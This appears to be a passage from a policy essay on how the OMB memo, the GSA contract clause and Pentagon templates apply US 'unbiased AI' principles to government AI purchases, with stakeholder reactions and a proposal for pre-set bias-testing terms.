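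In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo on how to apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the two principles without the example. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guidance and a way to report violations. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. But the memo does not set a minimum score, require a particular test or specify who should judge the responses. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

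The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, has since written its own contract clause. The June 2026 draft made the neutrality requirements stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops most of those requirements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model's use at any time.

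Will collected relieved but wary reactions in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

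The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change. The next day, the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks.

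There is a good argument for this flexibility, since a single test and error limit for every purchase would make little sense. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness will probably matter more than political neutrality. An elected government also has some right to decide what it wants from the products it buys, but that doesn't give it the right to decide what everyone else's assistants should treat as neutral.

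If an agency doesn't set an error limit in advance, a vendor doesn't know what standard to meet, and an official can look at the responses before deciding how many errors are too many. The agency could instead sample prompts from its own staff's work, appoint equal numbers of raters from opposing political sides and publish the largest failure rate it will accept. A vendor could then test its model against those terms before signing the contract, and critics could object to the choice of raters or the limit.
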